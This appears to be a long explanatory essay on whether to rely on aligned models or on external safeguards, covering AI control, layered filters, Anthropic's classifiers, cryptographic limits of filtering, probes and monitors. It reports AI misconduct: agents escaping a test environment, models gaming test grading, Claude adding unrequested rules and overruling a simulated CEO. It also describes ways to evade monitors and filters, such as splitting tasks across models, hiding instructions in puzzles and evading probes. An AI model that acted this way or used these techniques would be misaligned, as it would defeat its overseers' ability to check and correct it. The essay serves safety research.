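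Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, replied that stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research is valuable even if it isn't a complete plan. He wasn't persuaded that control deserved less than, say, a fifth of safety research, and thought its methods might also help with moderately superhuman models. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two of them had found where they disagreed, which was over how likely early scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but had not really debated it.

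Wentworth's objection weakens the claim that containment would be enough. It supports model alignment less than it may seem to, because a well-meaning model can also make mistakes that its users fail to catch. Getting correct research from an AI takes competence and reliable checking as well as good intentions.

### An AI with no reason to escape

Yudkowsky would instead avoid creating the contest. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* holds that developers should design an advanced AI so that it never comes into conflict with people. If they don't want an AI to use the internet, they should first ask how to build one that wouldn't misuse a connection if it had one. They should still leave it disconnected, just as engineers put a containment shell around a nuclear reactor that they don't expect to melt down.

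Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes three approaches. A directed AI does the right thing in a given area because that is its goal. A limited AI doesn't act, or even plan, in areas where its developers haven't finished aligning it. Opposing an AI means trying to stop it from doing harm that it would do if it could. Most sandboxes and monitors belong to this last approach, which Yudkowsky treats as a fallback.

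The off switch shows how hard this is to arrange. If programmers give an AI a goal that includes having an off switch, the AI may still have reason to keep people from pressing the switch. If they make the AI accept shutdown whenever people want to shut it down, it may have reason to influence what people want. Even an AI that fully accepts shutdown may first create another program to finish its task. Yudkowsky calls putting the principle into practice a major open problem. A developer today may therefore have to choose between relying on goals that nobody can verify and relying on a sandbox that engineers can partly test.

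Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, thought that giving an AI ethics would be one of the easier parts, because an AI able to manipulate people would already need to understand their morality. He proposed telling it to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. Language models can discuss moral questions in detail, which supports part of his view, but a model can understand a moral rule without its behavior depending on it.

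*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the character it wants its Claude models to have, makes the positive case for building values into a model. It compares clear rules with good judgment. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. But there are often situations they don't cover, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Judgment can adapt to new circumstances, although it is harder to predict and evaluate. A model with good judgment might not have cancelled the stranger's gym reservation, even though the software allowed it.

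Askell and colleagues also think judgment carries over to new situations better than rules do. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when that doesn't serve the person, the model might learn that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first, and act that way elsewhere. They present this as their current understanding. Experiments are needed to test whether training can reliably produce good judgment.

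Anthropic doesn't want to rely on Claude's judgment alone. Claude's constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions and favors firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where judgment may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. It also asks Claude to put supporting human oversight ahead of its broader ethics for now, because imperfect training could give a model harmful values without anyone intending it. This leaves a role for external safeguards, which would be more effective with a model that accepts oversight.

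### Aligned parts and an unaligned whole

Even if an aligned model is necessary, it may not be enough. *"Aligned" foundation models don't imply aligned systems* (2023), an online post, says the phrase "aligned model" is usually a type error, a programmer's term for treating one kind of thing as another. On this view, only the whole system can be aligned, and knowing that a model was trained to be polite does little to help predict what someone will build with it.

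The post dates from the first experiments with language-model agents. One commenter pointed out that aligning the model itself would matter more if developers trained models directly to pursue goals. Developers have since done so, and much of an agent's behavior now comes from its weights. The warning about combining parts still applies. Another commenter compared an AI system to a company that acts against its customers' interests even though every employee means well. In the example, a gym chain rewards staff for shorter service calls and fewer cancellations. Many small adjustments then produce a baffling phone menu for customers who want to cancel, though nobody intended it.

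Experiments have shown a related effect when the person combining the models means harm. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a leading model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that often complied but lacked skill. In one task, writing programs with deliberate security flaws, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 test cases, while neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone. The stronger model did only work that was harmless in itself, so the adversary didn't have to break its safeguards.

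Claude 3 Opus also generated the test questions, and GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact rates are uncertain. Jones and colleagues found that success tended to rise with the quality of both models. With Llama 2 70B, though, the choice of stronger model made little difference, since it reached 39% even with the smallest Claude 3 model. The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on a flaw that better alignment training or a classifier around the stronger model would fix.

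Anthropic later reported a real espionage campaign that followed a similar pattern, in which attackers gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks that concealed their purpose. Grace Kind (2025) cites this report in *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* and concludes that a system made of aligned models may not itself be aligned, because each model may see too little to recognize the harm.

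Kind also suggests that model alignment could still help, because whoever divides a complex operation into small tasks and combines the results has to understand the whole. If an AI does that work, it may recognize the purpose and refuse. Attackers could avoid this by coordinating the work themselves or using an unaligned model, so the protection depends on whether coordination requires abilities that only well-aligned models have.

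## The case for relying on both

Any written policy has gaps, and attackers can combine well-behaved models into a harmful operation. The large developers therefore work on both the model and the system around it, an approach engineers call defense in depth. It puts several protections between a hazard and an accident, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Nuclear plants, for example, have surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors.

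### Two lines of defense

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model. This requires telling good outputs from bad ones even when the model is more skilled than its overseers, so the researchers suggest using AI to help the overseers. For example, two copies of a model could look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge. Developers would train the model on the resulting judgments, then look for situations where it still behaves badly and train on those too.

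The second line of defense is meant to prevent severe harm if that training fails. Engineers treat the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank guards against a dishonest employee. They limit its access, log its actions and look for unusual behavior. A monitor that takes little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one. Shah and colleagues think good training could be sufficient in principle but expect it to leave gaps in practice.

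They would test the second line by having a red team, a group that plays the attacker, prompt or retrain the model to attempt harm and then measure how often it succeeds. This can provide evidence of safety even if no one has shown that the original model is aligned. However, the evidence must also rule out collusion between the model and an AI monitor.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on October 19, 2026, similarly has separate headings for safeguards, which prevent dangerous use of its models, and alignment, which means that the models don't cause harm on their own and behave as Claude's constitution describes. Under safeguards, Anthropic aims to have a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement by January 1, 2027. By the same date, it wants to keep central records of its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior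 by people or models.

The alignment heading currently has no such target. Anthropic retired its previous goal in October while it considers which goals would be most effective, though it still plans to keep the published constitution up to date. It had met much of the old goal, but had tested its arguments for the models' alignment less extensively than it intended. The target may be missing because it is much easier to say when an investigation system is finished than when a model is aligned, and its absence doesn't mean that alignment work has stopped. OpenAI decided to strengthen both kinds of protection after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

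### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a closer connection between the two. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers train a model in the usual way and audit it several times during training, using many methods at once. Some methods examine the model's internal workings, and others are designed to provoke bad behavior. If the developers find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They may also retrain the model if monitoring reveals problems after release.

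AI control only contains a misaligned model, whereas under the bumpers approach, an alarm is also a reason to change the model. For instance, when Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found that they were gaming the grading of programming tasks, and it partially fixed the problem by changing the training.

The plan depends on misalignment being easier to detect than to understand. Anthropic doesn't consider any single audit method reliable enough, but it expects half a dozen well-built ones to catch dangerous misalignment in AI with roughly the abilities of a human expert. It expects them to be less likely to catch it once AI reasons much better than people.

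Repeating the process also gradually selects for models that the audits can't catch. Suppose a fraction a of training attempts produce a dangerously misaligned model, and the audits pass a fraction e of those models and every good one. If developers keep trying until a model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is ae / (ae + 1 − a). If the audits miss 1% of misaligned models, that chance is about 1% when half of all attempts go wrong, but about 50% when 99% do. The figures are invented and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but it shows why good audits can't make up for training that almost never works. Anthropic thinks an excellent set of bumpers might withstand thousands of repetitions, while two or three bumpers could fail after a handful.

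### What two layers add up to

How much a second layer helps depends on how often both layers fail together. Suppose a model's trained refusal fails on 2% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, the filter also misses 5% of the requests that the model fails to refuse, so 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of harmful requests get past both. If the filter misses half of the requests that the model fails to refuse, 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% get past both, ten times as many.

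| Out of 10,000 harmful requests | Independent failures | Filter misses half of the model's failures | Filter misses all of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails to refuse | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Filter misses | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Both fail | 10 | 100 | 200 |

Testing the model and the filter separately would give the same results in all three cases. A developer can tell the cases apart only by testing the whole product, or by testing the filter on the requests that the model fails to refuse.

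The assumption of independence matters more as layers are added. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time and are no safer than one.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

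| Attempts | If 0.1% of attempts succeed | If 1% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A real attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. Attackers can also automate their attempts. Anthropic has an automated red-teaming system that takes a day or two to match or beat what people found over weeks or months. Account bans help by reducing the number of attempts. If a company bans an account after ten tries, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 10% chance per account, but may be able to open another account.

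### Why safeguards fail together

Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a 2026 paper on safeguards for AI agents, cites a classic study by Knight and Leveson. They found that separately written versions of the same program did not fail independently, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

A filter may make the same mistakes as the model it protects, because many filters are themselves language models trained on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models chose the same wrong answers more often if they were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

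A filter from another company may still fail on the same attacks as the model it protects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These studies measured wrong answers and forecasts rather than missed attacks, so they don't show how strongly the failures of two real safeguards would be correlated. They do give reason not to assume by default that safeguards fail independently.

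Two safeguards can also fail together because both lack the same information, as with the phishing email. An attacker who can test requests against the finished product makes joint failures more common by discarding requests that only one layer accepts and improving those that get past both.

When safeguards work well, it's hard to measure how much their failures overlap because there are few failures to compare. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defenses against jailbreaks. One, a separate guard model, blocked 96% of the attacks on a weakly aligned model, which left too few failures to show whether they coincided with the other defenses' failures. Similarly, a test of 10,000 harmful requests would give a developer about 200 failures to study if the model fails on 2% of them, but only about one if it fails on one in 10,000.

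The best case for combining alignment training with external safeguards is that they can work in very different ways. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model pretending to be aligned. The three methods that fit most easily into current training shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalized badly from its alignment training. The analysis was theoretical and exploratory, and it left out monitoring and similar controls, which Dung and Mai thought promising because they differ so much from the methods compared. For instance, a rule that blocks an agent from sending email doesn't depend on how anyone words a request.

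### When hardening a model backfires

Layers can also interfere with each other. Simeon Campos (simeon_c, 2026) argues in *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* that training a model to resist misuse can make it misaligned. Today's models have to refuse forbidden requests even under persistent, sophisticated pressure that no person could withstand. Campos thinks this makes them something like paranoid about anything near a forbidden topic, and that they may then act against their own users.

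The incident involved a swarm of AI agents and Campos's cofounder, known as Davidad. Campos compares what the agents told Davidad to the line in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the ship's computer defies an astronaut. Two days later, Campos concluded that the safety guardrails were to blame. Campos inferred this from a single case and proposes experiments to test it.

One experiment would give a model tasks ranging from closely related to cybersecurity to unrelated, and measure whether it misbehaves more near the forbidden topic. A positive result would be hard to interpret, since security tasks may also offer more opportunities to misbehave. A better experiment would compare models with more and less refusal training, each behind filters of varying strictness. This could separate the effect of the training from that of the topic. Campos suspects that filters alone might cause some of the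 problem, since a triggered filter can end an agent's run.

For now, Campos would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that end a run. Campos argues that skilled hackers get around these protections anyway, while ordinary companies lose help with their defenses. For biological weapons, Campos would keep the classifiers but remove the safeguards trained into the model. If developers found that their models were behind more than half of recent critical attacks, Campos would consider the case for removing the trained cyber safeguards overwhelming. But counting successful attacks doesn't measure how many others the safeguards prevented.

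Anthropic's own record is some evidence that the protections work. The company's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases of misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and in that case someone illicitly used a model's outputs to train another. However, the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and it predates the attacks that Campos has in mind.

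Other findings make it plausible that hardening a model has side effects. Li and Zhao showed that training against prompt injection could make models fail at harmless tasks, though this is different from turning on a user. Trained values can also lead a model to override people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Claude overruled a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive for apparently ethical reasons. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, called it "clearly an example of AI out of control" even if the motives were good. Neither finding shows that resistance to misuse caused the behavior.

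Anthropic addressed related complaints a few days after Campos's post, though not the post itself. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reported that some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. A dating company's founder said Claude had secretly added rules to ignore the skin-tone preferences of the company's users. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and attributed some reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. Anthropic said it was working to reduce this. That explanation is compatible with Campos's theory but doesn't identify the training that produced the habit.

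### When a safeguard hides the model

A good filter can also make it harder for developers to notice a badly aligned model. Suppose a new version of a model attempts harm in 2% of its tasks, up from 0.1%, while a better filter misses 0.5% of the attempts instead of 10%. Harm gets through in one task in 10,000 both before and after. A developer who looked only at harm to users would see no change, although the new version attempted harm 20 times as often. Users would be exposed to that increase as soon as someone ran the model without the filter.

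Developers can avoid this by counting the attempts that the filter blocks and by testing the model with its safeguards off, as OpenAI did with Astra. But training the model on those blocked attempts is risky. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor as a training signal may teach the model to hide its bad behavior rather than stop it. The remaining bad behavior would then be concentrated where the monitor can't detect it, so the two layers would fail together.

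Hidden safeguards cause a similar problem for outsiders. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards that made the model less effective at certain tasks, including some AI research. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's documentation, but users couldn't see when it was happening. After an angry reaction, the company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", according to Pearl. To a user, a safeguard like this looks the same as a model deliberately doing bad work, so outside researchers lose a way to detect real sabotage.

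### False comfort and misplaced effort

Some critics think that external layers distract from a bad model. In September 2026, after reports of many security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, US congressman Ted Lieu told the companies to overhaul how they build models. He objected to building something "evil, but for (porous) guardrails". Dung and Mai's work supports a more careful version of this concern. If safeguards tend to fail together, the risk of catastrophe is much higher than one would expect from their number, and developers should proceed more cautiously.

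Others think the focus on the model's character is the distraction. Stewartson (2026), in *"Swarms of Rogue Agents" Means MALWARE*, quotes Lieu's post but blames the incidents on incompetent engineering and security. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that making each model well behaved isn't enough once agents work together, because safety will also depend on their shared environment.

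Which layer a developer should work on more depends partly on where the layers' failures overlap. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 harmful requests get past both layers. The filter misses 500 requests, but the model refuses 400 of them. Catching those 400 in the filter would cut its miss rate from 5% to 1% without preventing any harm. Catching 50 of the other 100 would halve the harm but cut the miss rate only to 4.5%. A developer who measures each layer separately could therefore put a lot of work into improvements that make the product no safer.

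The same is true of the model, as long as the filter stays in place. Of the 200 harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, the filter stops 100, so correcting the model's response to those 100 would not make the hosted product safer. If the developer publishes the weights, however, users can run the model without the filter, and correcting any of the 200 failures would improve safety.

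## Whether a filter can judge a stronger model

In the earlier examples, the filter missed 5% of harmful requests. Real filters miss fewer on some subjects and many more on others. A company has to run its filter on every request, so it usually makes the filter smaller and cheaper to run than the model behind it. The filter may then have to detect harm in text that the model can interpret better than the filter can.

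### Anthropic's first classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the first version, which was designed to stop universal jailbreaks. These are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs many detailed and correct answers, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

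The researchers began with written rules about what to allow and block, which they called a constitution. It is a different document from Claude's constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules allowed explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but blocked explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests then generated requests to match the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks. They also added ordinary requests so that the classifiers would learn not to block them. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

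With this data, the researchers fine-tuned two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model generates it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To succeed, they had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody managed it in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. One attempt looked successful, but a software error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it.

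The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A more practical version stopped over 95% of a set of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, while the model's own training stopped 14%. This version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bounty program found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

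### Reading the whole exchange

Further testing showed that attackers could arrange a conversation so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. The new classifier more than halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws, but it needed 50% more computation than the old pair.

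To reduce computation, the researchers used two tiers, as OpenAI does. A classifier that uses less compute passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't by itself block the user, so the first stage can flag exchanges on weaker evidence.

In the final design, the first stage is a probe that reads the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It escalated about 5.5% of real traffic to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Probes add little computation because the model has already produced the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

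| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | Serious flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final design with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design used about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the older pair refused 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues measured it alongside the new designs, and by that comparison the drop is about a third.

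Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a flaw as serious if one strategy got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the questions. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight. The testers found one serious flaw, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

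These are good results, but testers found too few flaws to measure the improvement precisely. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four serious flaws on average. If the attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although the program's own testers had found none. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

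Other developers' safeguards have improved too. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still bypass every system they tested in some way.

A filter can also reduce what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak, because the strategies that get past it can make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two strategies of the kind that had worked against the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find strategies that reduce the model's capability less.

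Combining a probe with a separate classifier also reduces the risk that safeguards fail together. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

### What the cryptographers proved

Testing cannot show that a filter will stop every attack, and there are mathematical reasons to doubt that some filters could. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved several theorems about filters without access to a model's weights or activations.

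Their Theorem 1 concerns filters that read prompts. Let G be any source of harmless prompts that are varied enough to be hard to predict. Then there exist a model M′ and a second source of prompts, G′, which runs about as fast as G and can make M′ produce harmful outputs. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish the prompts from G′ from those from G. The filter has to accept most of the harmless prompts, so it can't block everything.

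A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the standard example, the creator multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solver receives n and another number, r, and must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n.

Someone who doesn't know p and q apparently has to start with r and square it t times modulo n, one step after another. The creator can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation much shorter. Suppose r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The creator knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so the exponent falls from 1,024 to 4 and two squarings give the same answer. Real puzzles use an n too large to factor in practice.

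In the proof, Ball and colleagues lock a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hide the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. They design M′ to find the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If such a filter could still reliably pick out these prompts, people could use it to break the puzzle early, which the theorem assumes is impossible.

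Theorem 4 concerns filters that read both the prompt and the answer. For every model M, there exist a model M′ that runs about as fast and a measure of harm H′ that rates the outputs of M′ as harmful. Again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can tell these outputs apart from those of M. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, as long as it can't break the cryptography.

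The second result is possible because H′ represents what happens in the world after someone uses the answer, which can amount to far more computation than any filter performs beforehand. For this proof, Ball and colleagues make the puzzle too long for the model or an efficient filter to solve, but not too long for H′.

### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems show only that filters fail for some models. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in a contrived way. The M′ of Theorem 1 acts exactly like the model it replaces on almost all ordinary prompts, but has a special routine for finding hidden puzzles. A developer has some reason to believe that ordinary training didn't produce such a routine.

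The researchers reply that flaws that looked artificial have caused real losses. In 2016, a thief exploited a supposedly theoretical weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain and took more than $60 million. The researchers also point out that someone who filters a model without seeing inside it can't know what kind of model it is. This is a strong argument against letting a regulator rely on an external filter for a model it can't inspect, but a weaker one against a developer relying on a filter when it has the weights and training records.

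A general-purpose model may not need a special routine, however, since it can follow instructions that a weaker filter doesn't understand. Ball and colleagues tested two small public filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), a later version of their paper. Llama Guard missed 34% of the prompts and ShieldGemma missed 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra work, Llama Guard missed 66% to 88%, depending on the disguise. ShieldGemma's results changed less because it already missed so many.

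These simple disguises show that a gap in ability matters in practice, but developers can train filters to recognize a known disguise. The theorem describes a disguise that no fast filter could learn to recognize. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any system of filters. Gluch told the magazine emphatically that people cannot align models externally, without understanding their insides. This holds for worst-case guarantees, but the theorems don't show that every filter around an existing model has a hole that someone can find.

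Theorem 1 also requires a large difference in speed between the filter and the model. For a puzzle that takes t steps, the formal version covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and t were a trillion, for example, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a million steps. A filter only 100 times faster than the model could take ten billion steps, so the theorem would not cover it. Strictly, the theorem describes how the gap grows as puzzles get longer, so it doesn't give a safe size for any real filter.

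Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs at least as many resources as capability, but they didn't prove this for ordinary models. Anthropic's final design adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, and it held up well against human testers. But those testers weren't using the attack in the proof, so the result isn't evidence against the theorem.

If a filter needed as much computation as the model, it could be as hard to trust as the model, which again raises the problem of who checks the filter. Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would align such a filter, and why a developer who succeeded wouldn't use it instead of the model.

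Theorem 4 doesn't depend on a difference in speed, so using a larger filter doesn't avoid it. But it applies only where the harm is hard to recognize from the answer. Ball and colleagues note that building an output filter is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Readable instructions for a known weapon would usually fall outside the theorem, so it matters less for the weapons questions that Anthropic's classifiers target than for advice whose effects are hard to predict.

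### Whether probes escape the result

Theorem 1 doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's activations. When M′ recovers a hidden instruction, that instruction must appear somewhere in its calculations, where a probe might detect it. Ball and colleagues don't rule this out. They conclude that successful filtering needs both access to the model's internals and computation comparable to the model's.

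Access may still not be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which Ball's coauthor Goldwasser helped write, describes two kinds of undetectable backdoors, or hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. No efficient test can find a black-box undetectable backdoor by querying the model, and even someone who can read all the weights can't find a white-box undetectable one.

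The white-box proof is much narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that it covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution. Language models have many layers, and their weights are set by training. Later researchers extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but can't work out how it operates, but this technique remains impractical. These proofs are also about inspecting a finished model, while a probe reads activations as the model answers, so they don't settle whether a probe could detect the trigger when it is active.

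Google's experience suggests that probes are useful but unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put such probes into its Gemini products. The best ones performed about as well as a full language model used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers redesigned the probes, and the new designs still did little to stop attackers who adapted to the defense.

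Anthropic argues that a user will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final answer. That may be true, but the model itself might be able to manipulate its own activations. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that models trained to evade probes could also evade ones not used in their training, which then caught only 4% of cases. If someone divides a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, a probe that examines one exchange at a time may also have nothing to detect.

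### Failures that nobody anticipated

Anthropic's classifiers are designed to detect harms already described in written rules. A filter meant to replace an aligned model would also have to catch harms that nobody has described. It is difficult to test whether a filter can do this, because commercial filters are trained on so many known failures that researchers can't easily find one outside the training data.

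Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own filters and testing them on seven kinds of failure left out of the training data. For example, an assistant claims that a software tool worked when it had failed, or writes insecure code. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

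They also tried adding two novelty detectors, which flag conversations that differ from the training data, whether or not they look harmful. One measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and the other measures how far the activations are from those for familiar conversations.

| Type of failure | Caught by the filter alone | Caught with both novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
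| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8% for the filter alone and 45.7% with both detectors, but these averages include the familiar conversations. For just the seven unfamiliar failures, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%.

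Commercial filters should do better than this, because they train on far more kinds of failure and may be larger. Larger filters caught more in these tests, but a small filter with novelty detection matched or beat a filter 20 times its size that lacked it. Running five filters together was no better than running one, because their scores were highly correlated.

Training a filter on more varied failures had limited benefit. When the researchers trained a filter on six of the unfamiliar failures and tested it on the seventh, it sometimes improved considerably. But for most of the failures, it did about as well as a set of filters each trained on only one of the six. Adding examples of a known failure can therefore teach a filter to catch it without helping much with new kinds of failure.

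Novelty detection causes false alarms because most unusual conversations are harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the filter alone flagged none of them, but the filter and the detector that measures activations together flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% without making it worse at catching failures. However, a developer has to notice the false alarms before fixing them this way, and users will have experienced them by then.

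### What a false alarm costs

Harmful requests are rare, so even a filter that flags few harmless conversations can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 100 of every million conversations are harmful and a filter catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless conversations, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If it flags 0.05% of them, it produces about 500 false alarms, and about 15% of its alarms are real.

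An average can also hide a high rate for particular users. In July 2026, Hugging Face needed to analyze the attack by OpenAI's test agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading commercial models. They had to submit large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

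The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own computers, which kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. Staff used the model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when they would normally have expected it to take days. In this case, the safeguards hampered the defenders but did not restrain the attacker.

Hugging Face didn't specify whether separate classifiers or the models' own refusals had blocked its work, so the case isn't evidence that trained refusal would have done better. Either safeguard would have processed much the same text, and attack code looks the same whether someone wants to use it or understand it. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues found cybersecurity a hard subject for filters.

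People drew different lessons from the incident. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that a company can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code during an attack. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. But Hugging Face itself wrote that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers.

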